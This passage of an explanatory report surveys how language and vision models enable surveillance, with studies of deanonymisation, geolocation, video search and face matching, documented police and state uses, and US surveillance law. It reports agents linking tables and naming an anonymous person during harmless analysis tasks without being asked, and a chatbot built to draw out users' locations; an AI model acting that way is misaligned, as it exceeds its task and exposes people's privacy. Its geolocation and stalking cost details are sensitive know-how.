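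Only GPT-5 with two ratings improved much on the older method. With four ratings, GPT-5 scored 94.8% and Claude 4.5 scored 97.3%, compared with 90.5% to 91.8% for the older method. The larger change is that the task takes less expertise, because the agents worked from only general instructions in plain language. They had to pick one history out of 1,000, which is much easier than searching the full Netflix release of nearly half a million subscribers.

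Ko and colleagues also used search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of usernames. From a pool of about 1.6 million, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web search named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers chose histories with distinctive details, this result doesn't show how often the agent would identify ordinary users. When the agent does identify someone, though, it links their name to every search in their history, including any about illness, debt or divorce.

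An agent may also link records when the user hasn't asked it to identify anyone. To test this, Ko and colleagues created pairs of tables with ten invented records each and one person in common. In one task, the user asked whether customers who wrote more reviews also spent more. Across such harmless tasks, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person 77% of the time, OpenAI's o4-mini 40% and GPT-5 13%. When the user explicitly asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, the figures rose to 92%, 48% and 85%.

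The tables were tiny, and every task required information from both, so links were unusually easy to find. Even so, a business analyst with a similar question could learn an anonymous reviewer's name without looking for it. GPT-5's low figure on the harmless tasks suggests a model can often do the analysis without naming anyone.

Conversations with chatbots may contain more clues than search histories, because chatbots ask follow-up questions and people answer them. Ko and colleagues could confirm only one person's identity from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and that person belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. A chatbot's questions could also be designed to draw out clues. In simulations by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 played a friendly companion whose questions were meant to reveal where users lived and their age and sex. Its guesses were correct 59.2% of the time, but GPT-4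 also played the users, who were invented people.

### Searching for beliefs and intentions

The same extraction lets an analyst search for everyone who fits a description. Once software has summarised each user's posts and converted the summaries into embeddings, the analyst can enter "people angry about the new immigration rules" instead of a target's profile and get a ranked list of accounts. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* gives examples of questions an intelligence analyst might ask, including who holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to join a protest against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the software can find an organiser who never uses the word "protest", because it compares meanings.

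Little is known about how accurate such searches are, and for some questions their accuracy can't be checked. If a model predicts that someone will attack a building and they don't, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped them. Searches for beliefs can't be checked without an agreed definition of the belief. According to Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance*, the US Department of Homeland Security uses digital tools to search visa and green-card applicants' posts for "extremist" rhetoric and "antisemitic activity", but it is unclear how officials define these terms.

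Lee and colleagues' study of party loyalty is some of the closest evidence, but guessing which of two parties someone supports is much easier than finding a handful of people with an unusual belief. When few people hold the belief, even a fairly accurate model will mostly flag people who don't hold it. A model's stated confidence is only a partial guide to whether it is right. Just Security cites a study in which five LLMs overestimated how likely their answers were to be correct by 20% to 60%. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the model's confident guesses were right more often than its less confident ones, so confidence can help an analyst rank the results even if the percentages are too high.

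Earlier monitoring gives some reason for doubt. Another Just Security article describes an official review which found that US agents searching social media for emerging threats had produced "information of limited value". Officials who reviewed the collection of visa applicants' social media usernames concluded that it added "no value" to screening. LLMs can interpret posts better than older software, but this won't help much if people rarely write about what they intend to do.

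### Public-health research

Public-health researchers use the same technique to learn how common something is, without needing to identify anyone. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested whether four LLMs could find tweets about opioids, which could help health agencies track overdose trends. Drug slang is ambiguous. "Fenty", for example, can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. On tweets containing that word, the LLMs had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.97, while the best list of drug terms scored 0.13.

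The researchers then replaced the slang with the names of Pokémon characters, to imitate terms too new for the models to have learned. On average, the LLMs still found 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Half the tweets in this test were about opioids, so the second figure would be lower on ordinary social media, where very few posts are. The result suggests that code words give people limited protection from a model that uses the rest of the sentence.

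Drug-safety researchers look for side effects in much the same way. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* explains that patients often describe them online before, or instead of, reporting them officially. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* describes an analysis of 391,461 Reddit discussions about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The analysis found known side effects and possible new ones, such as menstrual changes. Nobody had verified the patients' accounts, and Reddit users don't represent all patients, so the results can suggest side effects to investigate but can't show how often they occur.

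Carpenter and colleagues present their method as a way to find posts for monitoring trends. A monthly count of opioid posts doesn't require usernames, and it can show a trend even if the software mislabels some posts, as long as the error rate stays about the same. But the software has to label each post before anyone can count them, so an agency that keeps the usernames also has a list of suspected drug users.

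## What can a model work out from photographs and video?

The embeddings that let an analyst search posts by meaning also work for pictures. Someone looking for an event in recorded video used to have to watch the footage, unless the camera's software already had a category for that event. With a vision-language model, they can type a description instead. General-purpose models can also guess where a photograph was taken and judge whether two photographs show the same person, though they are much worse at matching faces than specialised software.

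### Searching by description

Search by description needs an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching pictures and sentences close together.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with their accompanying text from the internet. At each training step, the encoders turned 32,768 of these pairs into vectors. Training adjusted the encoders so that each picture's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector, and away from those of the other 32,767 texts.

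The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, f) = (q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ) / (|q| × |f|)

Here *q* is the vector for the query, *f* is the vector for a video frame, and |q| and |f| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the query "a person carrying a ladder" has the vector (2, 2, 1), and the archive contains three frames, each with its own vector. All four vectors have length 3.

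| Frame | Vector | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person carries a ladder past a shop | (2, 1, 2) | (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 | 0.89 |
| A ladder leans against a wall | (1, 2, −2) | (2 + 4 − 2) / 9 | 0.44 |
| An empty street | (2, −2, 1) | (4 − 4 + 1) / 9 | 0.11 |

The software shows the frames in this order. If the first frame weren't in the archive, the frame with the ladder against the wall would rank first, even though nobody is carrying the ladder. A ranking gives the best matches available, and it still takes a person or a cut-off score to determine whether any of them is right.

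The software does most of the computing before anyone types a query. It encodes each frame once and stores the vector, so for each new search it only has to encode the query and quickly compare it with the stored vectors. As with stored messages, this makes it easy to search footage for purposes other than the one it was kept for.

Older video analytics software could recognise only the categories its developers had chosen, such as "person", "car" or "bicycle". To add "person carrying a ladder", the developers had to collect and label example pictures and retrain the software. Radford and colleagues warned that CLIP, which removes this step, could make niche kinds of surveillance possible and reduce the skill they require. They thought CLIP had less to offer for common tasks such as face recognition, which already had large datasets and strong specialised systems.

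The researchers also tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras. Given at least six captions to choose from, CLIP picked the right one for 91.8% of the images. The researchers then added a caption that was nearly right, such as one describing a red car in a car park where the car was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time. These two figures add up to the original 91.8%, which suggests that CLIP still recognised the general scene but often got the detail wrong. When asked whether a small feature was present, such as a person standing in a corner, CLIP did little better than guessing.

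Those results are out of date because newer encoders are better. *ForeSea* (2026), which describes a system for searching surveillance video with text alone or text plus an image, compared several newer encoders with the original CLIP. Most retrieved the right clips substantially more often than CLIP did, especially among the first one to three results.

### Behaviour in video

A single frame can show an open car boot, but not whether someone is opening or closing it. *SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision models can tell apart opposite actions in surveillance footage, such as loading and unloading a vehicle or turning left and right. People generally do this easily, but the researchers found that it remains difficult for current models. The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the researchers had trimmed each clip to the action and cropped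 out most of the background.

They had more success asking a vision-language model to describe each picture or clip in words and then comparing the descriptions. On questions about how objects in a photograph were arranged, a small version of CLIP was right 36.5% of the time, against 31.9% for guessing. Using descriptions from InternVL3.5, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, raised accuracy to 47.9% on these questions and from 31.5% to 60.6% on counting objects. A search for "three men behind a van" depends on both abilities.

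*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 950 videos of real incidents, including fights, burglaries and road accidents. The software took one frame per second and asked a model whether the frame showed the type of incident in question. The most reliable of four models flagged something in more than 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%, which would leave a reviewer about five of the 34 hours of footage to watch.

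These two figures are weak evidence of accuracy. Software that flagged one frame in ten at random would also cut most of the review time and flag something in nearly every video. The researchers did check 5,909 frames by hand, and ranking the models by false positive rate gave the same order as ranking them by the researchers' own usefulness score. But they describe that score as a guide to sorting footage, not a measure of how accurately a model classifies each frame.

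The test also made the task easier by using each video's label to choose the question. Models were asked about fighting, for example, only in videos labelled as fights. An investigator who didn't know what had happened would have to ask about all 13 types of incident, and each extra question would add false alarms. Even with this help, the best model flagged nothing in up to a third of the videos, although in some of them the incident may have happened out of view.

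Both studies have authors who work for the video-surveillance company Milestone Systems or the cyber-intelligence company CY4GATE. Their experiments are still more informative than a vendor's or an official's statement that a product can "find" fights or thefts. Such a statement describes the searches the product accepts, not how often its results are right. To judge a product, a buyer would need its recall and false positive rate on footage from similar cameras. At one frame per second, a camera produces 86,400 frames a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 86 false alarms per camera a day.

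### Where someone took a photograph

In 2019, The Times reported that a stalker had found the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka's address from reflections in her eyes in a selfie. That kind of search used to take patience and local knowledge, but a general-purpose model can now attempt it for anyone who uploads a picture.

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested how well models can work out where a photograph was taken. Their benchmark, DoxBench, contains 500 photographs that they took on iPhones in six parts of California. They staged more than 100 of these to resemble pictures people share online, such as selfies near a house. They asked 13 models for the address of each place and compared the answers with those of 268 people who could search the web but had little experience of this task. They counted a guess as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the distance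 that California's privacy law uses to define precise location data.

Seven of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On average, they were precise 11.61% of the time with one guess and 14.95% with three. GPT-5 reached 17.40% with one guess and 22.03% with three. The human participants scored 6.01%.

Luo and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, so the scores combine a model's ability with its willingness to answer. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, gave a usable address for only 13% of the photographs on its first guess, but nearly half of those addresses were precise. GPT-5 gave a usable address for 78% of the photographs, and about 22% of those addresses were precise. GPT-4o may have answered only the easy cases, but a model that answers less often and more reliably can be more useful to someone trying to find a particular house.

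The most private photographs were the hardest to locate. First guesses were precise about 11 percentage points less often for pictures of homes than for pictures of people away from home. The rate was almost three points lower still for pictures of a person at home.

Other researchers have reported much higher and much lower scores, largely because they used different photographs. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southampton, compared 25 models on several sets of images. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) used street-view panoramas from near the world's largest cities.

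Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gathered 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything else that directly gave away the location. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and street-level images from many countries. This table gives one leading model's result on each set.

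| Photographs | Study | Model | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images resembling social media posts | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| Panoramas near large cities | Zhang and Cheng | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| Outdoor photographs without landmarks | Shi and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% |
| Flickr photographs | Jiang and colleagues | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 24.3% |
| Street-level images worldwide | Jiang and colleagues | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 7.0% |

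About 85% of the images resembling social media posts contained text, and a model can often match the name on a shop or a street sign to a known place. The 61% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 was better at locating images than the newer models. It placed only 19.1% of one set of Flickr photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, and 11.6% of street-level images from around the world within 100 km. Many of the street-level images show little more than a road and some vegetation, which can look much the same for hundreds of kilometres.

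Zhang and Cheng also used street-level images, but theirs were more likely to include something distinctive, because each was taken within 10 km of a large city's centre and showed the view in all four directions. Gemini's errors were smallest when its reasoning mentioned stations, bus stops or written text. Its guesses were usually either very close or very far off, and Zhang and Cheng suggest that accuracy often depends on whether a picture contains one decisive clue.

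Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs without obvious clues. Broad features such as climate, terrain and vegetation helped a model identify the region, but a precise guess usually depended on a small local detail. Luo and colleagues listed building styles, number plates and rubbish bins among the clues that models used most often. Few people would think to check for details like bins before posting a picture, even if they removed a street sign.

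The 7% for street-level images is probably too high. Jiang and colleagues found that 274 of the 5,000 images had GPS coordinates printed on them, which a model could simply read. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 348 images within 1 km. If these included all 274 with printed coordinates, it placed only 74 of the other 4,726, or 1.6%.

Their main finding came from comparing general-purpose models with specialised location software. In the usual Flickr test, a specialised system called GeoRanker placed 32.7% of the photographs within 1 km, compared with 24.3% for Gemini. GeoRanker looks for similar pictures in a database of photographs with known locations, and most of the test photographs came from people who had other pictures in that database. When the researchers removed those people's pictures, GeoRanker's score fell to 12.1%. It scored 25.1% with a control database of the same size, from which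 they had removed the test photographs and a random selection of others. Gemini didn't use the database, so its score stayed the same.

General-purpose models therefore seem to be better at working out where a photograph was taken when the photographer's other pictures aren't available. The flaw in the test also points to a risk, because people often take many photographs in the same few places. Anyone who shares the location of some of their pictures may make it easier to work out where the others were taken.

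Shi and colleagues' method costs about 17 cents a picture with Gemini-3-Flash and 12 cents with GPT-5-mini, which placed 17.0% of the photographs within 1 km of their true location. A stalker using Gemini-3-Flash could check 1,000 photographs for about $170. If the pictures were like those in the test, around 257 of the guesses would be within 1 km, but the stalker wouldn't know which ones. Several pictures of the same house would help, since correct guesses should cluster around one spot while wrong ones are more likely to scatter.

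Agents can also look for outside evidence. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses reverse image search to find similar pictures online, then reads the web pages where they appear. The agent improved on OpenAI's o3 by about 3% to 5% on average and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. Most of the models in the two 2026 studies were fast, cheap versions, so their developers' strongest models may do better, particularly with tools like these.

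### Matching faces

A model can identify someone in a photograph by recalling their name or by comparing their face with another picture. CLIP was an early example of a model that learned names from captions without special training. Given a photograph of a celebrity, it picked the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 options and 43.3% of the time from 1,000. Radford and colleagues expected more powerful models to need fewer pictures of each person, but most private individuals have few captioned photographs online for a model to learn from.

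A model can compare two pictures of faces without having seen the person before, but general-purpose models are much worse at this than dedicated face recognition systems. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave openly available models pairs of faces and asked whether both pictures were of the same person. Guessing would be right half the time, and many of the models did no better. The best general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.10% across six sets of photographs, compared with 97.31% for a dedicated system, so it made about seven times as many errors. The gap was widest for pictures taken decades apart, where the scores were 66% and 98%.

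Bigger models didn't always score higher. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70.29%, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.60%.

Surveillance cameras often record in near-infrared at night, which makes faces harder to match with ordinary photographs. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tested whether newer open models, including Qwen3-VL, could match ordinary photographs with infrared and thermal images. A system trained for this task beat all of them. On thermal images, Qwen3-VL did better than an ordinary face-recognition system on one measure, but worse when only 1% of pairs of different people could be wrongly accepted as matches.

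Models seem to match people more accurately when they have several pictures of each person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when software is set to miss true matches as often as it accepts false ones. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it was 34.39% on a test averaging fewer than four pictures per person and 8.54% on one with about 20. The researchers attribute the difference to averaging, which partly cancels out errors in individual comparisons. Video can supply many frames of the same person, so results from single photographs may understate what a model could do with footage.

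But comparing every picture of one person with every picture of another takes a lot of computing. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a powerful graphics processor to make 10,000 comparisons with each model, or nearly three minutes per comparison. At that speed, checking one person against a database of a million people would take more than five years. A dedicated face recognition system is faster because it turns each face into a vector once and then compares the vectors, much as CLIP does with whole scenes.

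None of these three studies of face matching included the leading commercial models, so they can't show how well the strongest models match faces. That ability may not matter much to an organisation that runs a surveillance system, because it can use dedicated software to identify a person and a vision-language model to describe what that person is doing.

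## Who uses these models to watch people, and what does the law allow?

Tests on posts and photographs show how models could help someone watch people, but not who is using them this way. Police forces and intelligence services rarely publish their methods, and companies that sell surveillance tools have reason to exaggerate. Much of what people call AI surveillance relies on older, specialised software, such as number-plate readers and face recognition, rather than on general-purpose models.

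### A tool for monitoring protests

One of the best-documented cases comes from OpenAI, which could read what the users typed. Its report *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that the company banned. The users wrote in Chinese, kept Chinese business hours and were working on software they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. They had ChatGPT write sales descriptions of it and debug what looked like its code.

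According to the sales descriptions, the software collected posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit. It looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Some of the screenshots they asked it to translate showed announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

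OpenAI saw no sign that the software itself ran on its models. The model named most often in the code was Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's small open-weight model. If the operators ran that model on their own computers, neither OpenAI nor Meta could see it being used to read people's posts.

OpenAI had the code and the sales text, so someone was almost certainly developing such a tool. The evidence that it worked is much weaker. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the code, and the claims about embassies and agents come from people trying to sell the product.

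### Searching an enemy's cameras

Evidence on video surveillance comes mostly from interviews. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a syndicated Financial Times article, draws on interviews with nearly a dozen people, including intelligence officers and security officials from four countries. It reports that Israel took vast amounts of footage from Iran's traffic cameras and searched it with AI, which helped establish when and where Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would meet his closest aides on 28 February 2026, the day Israel and the United States attacked.

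Older video software offered a few dozen preset searches, but the newer tools let officers search for two men handing over a bag, a vehicle with fresh paint, or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. A European official whose country uses the technology in its own cities told the newspaper that it could search for "behaviour, not objects".

Most of these sources are unnamed, and Israel combined the footage with other intelligence, including from human informants, so outsiders cannot tell how much the video search contributed. Alexander Bortnikov, who runs Russia's FSB security service, warned publicly that Israel and the United States had located Iranian officials partly through "backdoors" in Tehran's cameras. His warning supports the account of the hacking, since it shows that the Russians believe it, but it provides little evidence about the AI.

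The claim about behaviour also goes beyond what models could do in the published tests, where they had trouble telling whether a person was loading or unloading a van. Intelligence services may have better software. They can also tolerate more mistakes than a police force that wants to make an arrest, because they can check each result against phone intercepts or an informant before acting.

According to the same article, Iran hacked security cameras in Israel but couldn't process the constant stream of images, which limited what it gained. But Israel's most advanced systems failed to find the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar during the war in Gaza, even with software to detect his distinctive walk. Israeli troops killed him in what the military called a chance encounter, after a drone had filmed him in a scarf and goggles without identifying him.

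China is starting to buy similar technology for use at home. Procurement records show spending on cameras and software that can interpret scenes and retrieve footage from written prompts. These records are good evidence of what officials want, but not of how widely they use the technology or how well it works. Better-known Chinese examples involve older software. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* describes how a camera at a Beijing junction recognised Lao Duan, a man on a debtors' blacklist. A large screen nearby then displayed his name, face and identity number, which requires face recognition and a database but no language model.

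### Police searches in the United States

Use by American police is better documented, because their search logs sometimes become public. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company with cameras in more than 6,000 communities, built its business on number-plate readers. In August 2025 it announced software that lets police search its records and images in ordinary language, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). According to the ACLU of South Dakota, one of the company's examples was a search for a "landscaping trailer with a ladder", which a plate reader alone could not find.

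Police have also used this kind of search on people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* examined data on a feature called FreeForm and found at least hundreds of searches for particular people. Officers typed descriptions such as "person on skateboard", and some mentioned the person's race or signs of their politics. A single search could cover many hundreds of cameras. The data is strong evidence that police use the feature but doesn't show how often they found the right person.

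*Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 log entries in which police pulled footage of people in cars or on foot and labeled the search "loitering". Few officers would have spent an afternoon watching recordings to find someone who was standing around, but a search that takes seconds is worth running for much smaller matters.

Police can use OS Investigate, a newer Flock product, to start a search without a suspect or even a crime. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises an investigation by WIRED reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron, who reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The tool can combine vehicle scans with arrest records, emergency calls and commercial identity databases. Of the ready-made prompts they examined, 14 need no plate, name or physical description.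 For these, the officer enters a place, a period and a pattern of behaviour, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that fit.

One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Suppose 2% of a city's 100,000 vehicles do this in any three-day period, and five of them belong to a gang of shoplifters. A tool that finds all five also returns 1,995 other vehicles, so only 0.25% of its results belong to the gang. It can then attach names, addresses and relatives to the plates, which may make a very weak lead look like the result of an investigation.

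WIRED has good evidence of what Flock designed, but little of what happens in practice. The files didn't include the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. Flock didn't dispute the features but said the product was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before a wider release.

The evidence that officers abuse the older plate readers is much firmer. The Washington Post counted at least 50 law-enforcement officials accused of or charged with such misuse, including stalking former partners. Of these cases, 46 involved Flock cameras. In August 2026 Flock cut its default storage period to seven days, added automatic lockouts for unusual activity, and said that by the end of the year officers would have to attach a case code to each search. Critics say controls on individual officers' searches may not work for a tool that generates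 leads automatically.

Police sometimes use vision and language software in the same case. In Texas, officers searched more than 80,000 Flock license-plate cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. They then used Draft One, a product from the police supplier Axon that turns body-camera audio into a written report, as 404 Media found in *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. Flock's chief executive said the search was only for the woman's safety because her family was worried, but 404 Media reported that the whole investigation took place at the request of her abusive partner. The plate search was the intrusive part, and it didn't need a language model, which only saved the officers time writing the report.

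### Immigration enforcement

Immigration enforcement shows why the two kinds of software need separating. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the data company Palantir, to link government and commercial records, as Just Security explains. Linking records reveals connections between people who share an identifier, such as a phone number that appears in two databases, and it doesn't require a general-purpose model.

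Such a model could also summarise an applicant's posts in another language or link two accounts that share no identifier. Schneier on Security cites a report that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, is rapidly expanding AI surveillance of immigrants, protesters and journalists, including their social media accounts. This evidence is second-hand, and "AI" there also covers face recognition, so it is better evidence that monitoring is growing than of which models are used.

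### Finding suspects and missing people

Police and vendors defend these tools mainly as a way to find people quickly. According to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*, Flock markets searches by clothing and other vague details and says its plate readers don't recognise faces. Such searches could help find a missing child, for example. Her parents may know only that she wore a yellow coat and left the park at about four o'clock. Officers may take a day to find her by watching recordings from 50 cameras, but a model that ranks the footage could show them a likely match within minutes. As long as a person checks the match, a wrong one takes a few seconds to rule out.

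A search like this is limited in purpose, place and period, unlike continuous monitoring, and evidence that one works doesn't justify the other. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that 293 plate readers in Oakland, California, recorded over 638 million plates in 2025, or about 6,000 per camera each day, and that hardly any matched a real crime. Officers elsewhere have credited the cameras with reducing violent crime.

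Neither point shows whether the cameras are worth having. Almost every car on the road belongs to someone the police aren't looking for, so the share of matches will always be low, but one match could solve a murder. Violent crime can also fall for reasons unrelated to cameras. A useful study would count the cases police solved only because of the system and compare similar cities with and without it.

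### Chilled speech

Surveillance can also affect people the police never contact, if they avoid saying or doing lawful things because someone may be watching. Schneier on Security draws on a book by the legal scholar Jon Penney to argue that AI will make this much worse. In Penney's account, people censor themselves more when surveillance is personal, has uncertain rules or is backed by authority, and these effects add up.

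The article argues that automated surveillance could hold back social change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once both illegal and widely thought immoral. Opinion changed before the law did, but only because some people broke the law and others saw that little harm came of it. By this argument, if cameras and software had caught every offence, others would have had no such examples to learn from.

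This argument is not based on measurement, and it assumes near-perfect enforcement, which no current system provides. There is some evidence that awareness of surveillance changes behaviour. Penney reported in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. But that study covers what people read, not what they say, and it predates these models. The Chinese reports that OpenAI found describe dissidents who posted less or stopped altogether, but those people had been directly harassed.

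It is hard to study whether surveillance deters speech because researchers can't count the posts people decided not to write. Several American communities have cancelled or reconsidered their contracts for Flock cameras. Researchers could look for an effect by checking whether attendance at protests or public meetings changed there, compared with similar places that kept the cameras.

### Warrants for location data

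American law limits how the government obtains information more than how it uses it. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. For decades, however, courts held that people lost this protection for records they had shared with a business, such as a bank or phone company, a rule known as the third-party doctrine.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to records of which phone masts a person's phone had connected to. It held that the government needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of these records because they could reveal so much about someone's life. The Court was concerned partly because phone companies keep such records on everyone, so police can trace the past movements of a person they had no reason to follow at the time.

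The Supreme Court of the United States extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which it decided on 29 June. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which asks who was near a place at a given time instead of where a known suspect went. It worked in three steps:

1. Google supplied nameless location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
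2. Officers narrowed the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including outside the circle.
3. Officers narrowed it again, and Google gave them three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors then charged.

The Court held that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Google's records were more revealing than those in *Carpenter* because they located a phone to within about 20 metres and did so an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101. The majority rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, partly because police could choose those two hours from a record of everywhere the person had been.

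But the Court didn't decide whether this warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the appeals court. Police may therefore still use geofence warrants, but they don't know exactly what makes one valid. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has since moved users' location data onto their own devices and says it can no longer answer such requests, so the ruling may matter most for location data that other companies hold.

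### Buying the same data

Government agencies can also buy location data, and they argue that they don't need a warrant to do so. They read *Carpenter* as applying only when the government compels a company to produce records, whereas data brokers sell them willingly. Just Security lists several known purchases. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day.

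*Chatrie* gives opponents of these purchases a new argument. The majority wrote that ordinary phone use doesn't count as sharing private information in a way that lets companies pass it freely to the government. If so, it is hard to see why paying the company should make a difference. The government can reply that police had demanded the records in both cases, and that the Constitution doesn't stop it from buying what anyone else can buy.

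Congress has not yet settled the question. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up. A broader bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in mid-2026, according to Just Security.

Because of these purchases, an official can promise that there is no "mass domestic surveillance" while an agency analyses data on millions of Americans. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, having refused to drop a contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban was unnecessary because law and policy already barred such surveillance. OpenAI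 said its own agreement banned it.

The scope of such a ban depends on what counts as surveillance. Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for ten million phones. An analyst asks a model which phones were near a protest on Saturday, where they usually spend the night, and who lives at those addresses. Nobody has intercepted a message or forced a company to hand anything over. On the government's reading, buying the records is not mass domestic surveillance, and the analysis uses data the agency already holds lawfully. But the protesters lose as much privacy as they would if a court had ordered a phone company to produce the same records.

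A contract that bans "mass domestic surveillance" without defining it adds little to existing law. To stop an analyst from using a model to profile Americans from purchased data, the contract would have to bar that activity explicitly.

The government's internal rules also leave much to the agencies. A 2024 framework asks for extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data, but each agency decides what is sensitive, and the framework doesn't list location data as an example. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced the Biden administration's 2024 rules on AI in national security. It requires that uses of AI respect civil liberties and privacy law, but leaves the details of how agencies should ensure this to a further framework, which was due in September 2026. A Just Security writer from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that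 campaigns for surveillance reform, thought even the Biden rules had left agencies too much discretion.

### Foreign intelligence after Section 702

The government also places its foreign intelligence programmes outside the definition of domestic surveillance, because they don't target Americans. The best-known, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from US companies, without a separate court order for each person. It had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security. When a target wrote to an American, the agencies collected the American's messages too, and the FBI has searched these communications for information about Americans millions of times. The court that oversees the programme found "persistent and widespread" violations of the rules, including searches for people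 arrested at protests.

Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but collection under it didn't stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain in force until they expire. The court reportedly gave its last approval, for one year, in March 2026, so the programme can run until about March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

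The government told reporters that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). In November, supporters in both parties were trying to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably want reforms. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were among those pushing for renewal, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

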